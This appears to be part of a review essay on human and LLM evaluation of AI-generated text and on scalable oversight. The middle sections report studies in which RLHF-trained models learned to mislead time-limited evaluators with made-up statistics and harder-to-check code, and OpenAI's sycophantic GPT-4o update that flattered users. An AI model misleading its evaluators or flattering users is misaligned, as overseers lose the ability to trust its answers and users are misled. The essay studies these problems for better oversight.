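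Yang and colleagues found that, after allowing for year, subject and conference, papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely as other papers to include a human evaluation. Perhaps researchers who take more trouble over evaluation use both. Some of the decline in human evaluation comes from a shift in subject, since work on question answering has grown fastest and uses human evaluation about half as often. Even after these adjustments, papers from 2025 were about 14% less likely than those from 2020 to include human evaluation, though the margin of error almost includes no decline. Cheap LLM judges may still have contributed to the decline by allowing many new projects to start without human raters, which this analysis would not detect.

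Surveys like these can count what papers report but can't establish whether an evaluation was valid. The GPT-3 study would do well on a reporting checklist because it gave its instructions, pay, entry requirements and agreement figures, yet its untrained raters did no better than chance. A badly described evaluation may still have been sound. The surveys also can't establish whether Clark and colleagues changed research practice, because LLM judges and new kinds of generation task spread during the same years, and there is no comparable group of researchers who never heard of the study.

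### Crowdworkers or LLM judges

If untrained crowdworkers judge poorly, a capable model might do better. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, provide some of the best evidence for this. They took classification tasks from 14 political science papers, such as deciding whether a text concerned fiscal policy. The three researchers, all doctoral students, and 13 language models each applied the same written rules to 100 texts per task. They also recruited 165 crowdworkers, who each classified 20 texts from one task.

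On the seven tasks where the students agreed with one another most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an agreement with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, agreement among the students was only 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them was between 0.29 and 0.44. The crowdworkers agreed with the students less than the models did on both sets of tasks.

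People and models also tended to disagree about the same texts, which suggests that many disagreements came from unclear texts or rules. When the researchers rewrote one vague set of rules, agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to that level.

These were yes-or-no classifications, so the results may not carry over to judging whether a story is good. The students also had no practice or discussion, and a trained team would probably have agreed more and set a higher standard. GPT-5.5 helped draft the rules, which might have favored the models, but the main findings held when Nakamura and colleagues repeated the exercise with three original rulebooks.

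Crowdworkers can now use language models themselves. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed a language model had written. Their most common clues were an AI-like style and suspiciously fast work, so some may have been mistaken, and others may have missed cases. Researchers with more than five years' experience reported the problem more often (60%). These figures count researchers rather than answers, so they don't measure what share of crowdworkers' writing comes from AI.

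The 2021 advice to ask raters for their reasons is now less useful because a worker can have a chatbot write a plausible explanation in seconds. The survey covered only written answers, but Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, warns that crowdworkers may also have a language model do the rating. A researcher who hires unsupervised crowdworkers may then be paying for an LLM judge without knowing which model it is or what instructions it received.

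The case for keeping human evaluators is strongest for ratings of quality. Yang and colleagues collected comparisons of LLM and human judges from 70 papers. Agreement was moderately high for overall quality, but the typical correlation for fluency and coherence was about 0.4 or lower. Agreement was also poor on whether a text was useful for its task. An LLM judge may therefore be good enough to rank models but still describe their faults poorly.

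Some of this disagreement may come from the human raters. The English teachers who rated GPT-2's stories hardly agreed with one another about coherence, and no judge can closely match ratings this noisy. A fair test would compare the LLM judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, following Nakamura and colleagues. But LLM judges also have biases. Dhar and colleagues cite studies in which the order and length of the texts affected the verdict, and others in which automatic metrics favored text resembling the output of the model behind the metric. Collecting more verdicts from the same model would not remove such biases.

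A recent model now looks like a better choice than a crowd of unvetted workers for applying a clear written rule. Researchers who use an LLM to judge quality still need some careful human ratings to check whether they can trust its judgments on their particular question.

### Repeating published evaluations

Researchers also test human evaluations by repeating them, as partner laboratories do in the ReproHum project with published evaluations in language processing. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) describes a repeat of an evaluation from a 2020 study of explanations for fact-checkers' verdicts. Three new raters, all doctoral students familiar with fact-checking, ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims by how well they covered the important points. A person had written one explanation, and two models had produced the others.

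The main result held in the rerun. The human explanations had an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best, followed by the better model at 1.83 and the other at 2.03. The original averages for the same claims were 1.47, 1.69 and 1.88. However, one of the three new raters ranked the better model ahead of the human explanations. Agreement among the raters was low both times, with an alpha of 0.35 in the rerun and about 0.27 in the original, so an average can be fairly stable even when raters differ a good deal.

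This was a single criterion with three raters, so it is weak evidence of how often evaluations hold up in general. The crowdworkers' story ratings were less stable and led to different conclusions on different days. Successful reruns may also give too favorable an impression, because they depend on the original researchers' help. Loakman and Lin, for example, had the original data and clarifications from its authors. Reiter reports that many experiments can't be repeated, partly because their authors don't support the attempt. A 2023 paper from the project lists the main obstacles in its title: "Missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws".

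### Expert graders and real work

Some researchers have moved toward what Clark and colleagues recommended. Reiter, who has worked in the field since about 1990, has the impression that there are more evaluations in which knowledgeable people mark specific problems in a text instead of scoring it. The survey by Mei and colleagues suggests that expert raters are common, since half of the papers that said anything about their raters' background described them as experts in the subject. No earlier survey used the same measure, so it is hard to say how much their use has grown.

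Two benchmarks from 2025 apply expert judgment to whole pieces of work. For OpenAI's GDPval, professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks based on their own jobs and the finished work for each. Other professionals in the same occupation compare that work with a model's attempt, without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, by Mazeika and colleagues, uses paid freelance projects. Its graders decide whether an AI agent's result is at least as good as the human professional's.

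Both designs avoid several weaknesses of the 2021 task. The graders have a human example for comparison, and they judge whether the work meets a practical need, so sounding human is not enough. But they still judge only a finished product. Nobody uses the model's work and records what happens, as a full extrinsic evaluation would require.

Bean and colleagues' 2026 study of health advice, which Reiter describes, shows why testing with human users can matter. Language models did well when given a written medical scenario directly, and also when another model played the user. They did much worse with human users, who often explained the situation confusingly. Experts grading only the answers to the written scenarios would have missed the problem.

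## Experiments on non-experts judging more capable models

Debates about human evaluation often merge three separate questions about health advice: who wrote it, how well it reads, and whether it is correct. The researcher knows who wrote each text, having assembled them. How well a text reads often has no definite answer, because readers can reasonably want different things. Whether the advice is correct usually does have an answer, but the judge may be unable to find it, and for the hardest questions perhaps nobody knows it yet.

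People who can't tell who wrote a text may still be able to tell whether it is right. A reader who doesn't know whether a person or a program wrote "17 × 23 = 381" can still work out that the product is 391. Conversely, someone who recognizes a chatbot's style at once, as the frequent AI users did, may not know whether the dose it recommends is safe. The GPT-3 study therefore doesn't show how often people would accept GPT-3's false statements. But it gives a reason to worry, because its raters attended mostly to form, and a false statement can be faultless in grammar, spelling and style.

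### Human ratings as a training signal

Raters' mistakes matter more when developers use ratings to train models as well as to compare them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first rate or compare a sample of a model's answers. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The first model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If raters tend to approve a certain kind of mistake, the reward model will learn to score it highly, and training can make that mistake more common.

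Raters seem to miss more mistakes when a text is worded confidently. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in either a cautious or an authoritative tone. Crowdworkers checked the texts for errors and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Because there was no answer key, the researchers also checked about 60 texts in each style themselves. In the cautious texts, the crowdworkers reported factual errors 7.1% of the time and the researchers 12.5%. In the authoritative texts, the figures were 2.2% and 24.6%. The researchers' samples are too small to establish that the authoritative texts contained more errors, but the crowdworkers clearly missed most of the errors in them. They could have found these errors without specialist knowledge by patiently looking things up.

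In a separate test, Hosking and colleagues found that overall quality scores dropped much more when a model refused a reasonable request than when it made a factual error. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to score a wrong answer higher than a refusal.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators, 35 freelancers who were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could write and run their own tests. Both tasks had known right answers, and the evaluators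 mainly lacked time.

The researchers trained the reading model once with a reward model based on ratings of similar answers and once with one based on users' general preferences between chatbots. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they imitated the students' habit of running a few simple checks by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests. The table shows how the evaluators did before and after the model was trained. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

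| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before | After | Wrong answers accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the models were hardly more accurate than before. They accepted wrong answers 18 to 24 points more often, and in one version of the reading task they did worse than guessing. Lack of effort doesn't explain these results, since the evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

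Nobody had told the models to mislead, but the training rewarded any output that won approval. Before this training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot. Afterward, it argued more consistently and backed wrong answers with more convincing false evidence, including made-up statistics. The programs written by the trained model were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which some faulty programs passed.

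It is doubtful how far this applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model received only the first few hundred words of each passage during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. Under those conditions, a model can still learn to write convincing answers but has little chance to learn to give correct ones.

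Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training based on general preferences, using full passages, a newer model and a few smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the other two versions. Wen and colleagues' measurements of their evaluators are still valid, since people did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. But the size of that increase is probably a poor guide to what happens when a model has enough information to answer correctly.

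### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a related problem with a widely used model in late April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on May 2. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also acknowledges that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

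Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update because the users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

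This was the company's early assessment of its own mistake, and the company had changed several things at once, so the effect of the ratings alone is unknown. The case also concerns approval more than correctness. There is often no right answer to check flattery against, and users could reward it by rating highly what pleased them at the time, even if they knew as much as the model.

### Help from the models themselves

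Non-experts may judge better with help. Research on scalable oversight studies how to supervise AI systems on tasks where they know more or can do more than the supervisor. Much of it assumes that recognizing or criticizing an answer is easier than producing one.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people hard multiple-choice questions and an unreliable chatbot. Some questions came from academic and professional exams, and others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to search. With the chatbot's help, participants answered 75% of the exam questions and 77% of the story questions correctly. They scored 57% and 49% on their own, and the chatbot's best scores without them were 66% and 67%. Participants found it useful to ask for individual facts, to request quotations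 they could check, and to restart the conversation and ask the chatbot about each option separately.

These averages come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues left out two others because their scores without help, 84% and 89%, were too high for them to represent non-experts. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which would be impossible if nobody knew it. The chatbot wasn't told to mislead people, but they still believed some of the false claims it made confidently. In the group's pooled answers to the exam questions, those given with 99% confidence were right 81% of the time.

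In a debate between models, the judge sees an opponent's criticism of each argument. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for opposing answers to a question about a story. The human judges could not see the story, but software marked which quotations really came from it. They picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. The researchers had assigned the single adviser to argue for the wrong answer in half the cases.

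The researchers tested how making the models more persuasive affected the accuracy of judges' verdicts. When the judges were language models, their verdicts became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did. Persuasive skill apparently helped the truthful side more when an opponent could reply.

Khan and colleagues cite two 2022 experiments by Parrish and colleagues in which one or two rounds of debate did not help people answer hard reading questions. Khan and colleagues' own judges were a selected group, 21 of the 30 people they had trained, and could have understood the story if they had been given it. Without verified quotations, a debater could have invented a version of the story in which its answer was correct. Judges of a scientific dispute might instead need to trust a whole body of literature or experimental data.

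A language model that could read the stories was right 92.5% of the time on a larger set of these questions. People who could trust such a model would do at least as well by asking it directly, but debate is meant for situations in which they can't trust the model.

### When the adviser is usually right

In everyday use, people often judge a model they know is right most of the time, and they have usually seen its answer before they start checking. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of this situation. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and each had two possible answers, one known to be correct. Most participants had little relevant knowledge.

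In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, before and after talking with an OpenAI model from 2023. When asked directly, the model answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half the participants also read arguments that the model had written for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate.

The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answers. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had gotten wrong, but missed roughly 100 that it had gotten right.

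People who had read both arguments were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the questions the model had got wrong, those who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they cite a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues that found the same pattern with language models as judges. Reading both sides may help most when the model is mistaken.

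The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question searching the web. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time, and it argued for the answer it had chosen, with no instruction to deceive. The freelancers' final accuracy was 74% without the list and 73% with it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to be useful, so better suggestions might have helped.

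Another ten people never saw GPT-4's answers and reached 73% by searching alone. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study. Seeing the answers may have lowered some people's scores, but the group was small and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random.

The freelancers' confidence is better evidence of bias. They were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of a later group who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people found support for some of GPT-4's claims and took it as support for the conclusion. This is an easy mistake to make because a wrong answer can contain many true statements.

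Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the data from Bowman and colleagues' experiment. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they talked longer with the chatbot than when they asked it once or not at all. Perhaps participants did well by answering the questions they knew and trusting the chatbot on the rest. That strategy would become less useful as models came to know nearly everything their users know. But people may also talk longer about harder questions, and Recchia and colleagues don't think their explanation accounts for the results on the story questions.

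The debate experiment looks more encouraging than these two studies partly because its single adviser was so poor that someone who always believed it would have been right only half the time. An adviser that is right three times in four is harder to improve on, and people have better reason to trust it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight method did better than people who simply consulted a modern model about the answer it preferred.

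The models in these experiments were also much weaker than today's. In 40 of the 72 cases where participants in the first study overcame the model's mistake, they had caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. A more consistent model would give them fewer chances to do this, whether or not its answers were right.

### Dividing the work among specialists

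Some questions may need more knowledge than any one expert has, but an expert can often still rule out an answer. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may be sure the heart is not the problem. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes using such judgments to estimate how often a model is right.

Their method needs multiple-choice questions and one specialist for each option. For each question, the researcher picks a specialist at random and asks whether that person's option is correct. If the specialist says no, the researcher records whether the model avoided the rejected option. With K options, and q as the share of these cases in which the model avoided it, the estimate of the model's accuracy is

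accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

Suppose there are four options and the model is right 70% of the time. It always avoids the rejected option when it is right, and does so two times in three when it is wrong, because the rejected option is one of the three wrong ones. It therefore avoids the rejected option 90% of the time (0.7 + 0.3 × ⅔), and the formula gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, which matches the model's actual accuracy.

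A rejection carries less information than a full answer. In this example, a researcher would need about 386 rejections to match the precision of 100 questions with known answers. The formula also magnifies the specialists' mistakes. If one rejection in 20 ruled out the right answer, the estimate would fall from 70% to about 61%.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing benchmarks, including medical and financial ones, and also used the estimates to improve an AI system. Specialists can judge an option without seeing the model's answer or arguments, so the model has no chance to persuade them. But the right answer must be on the list of options, and each specialist must be able to recognize when an option is wrong. Much of what people ask current models for, such as a long report or a new program, doesn't come with such a list.
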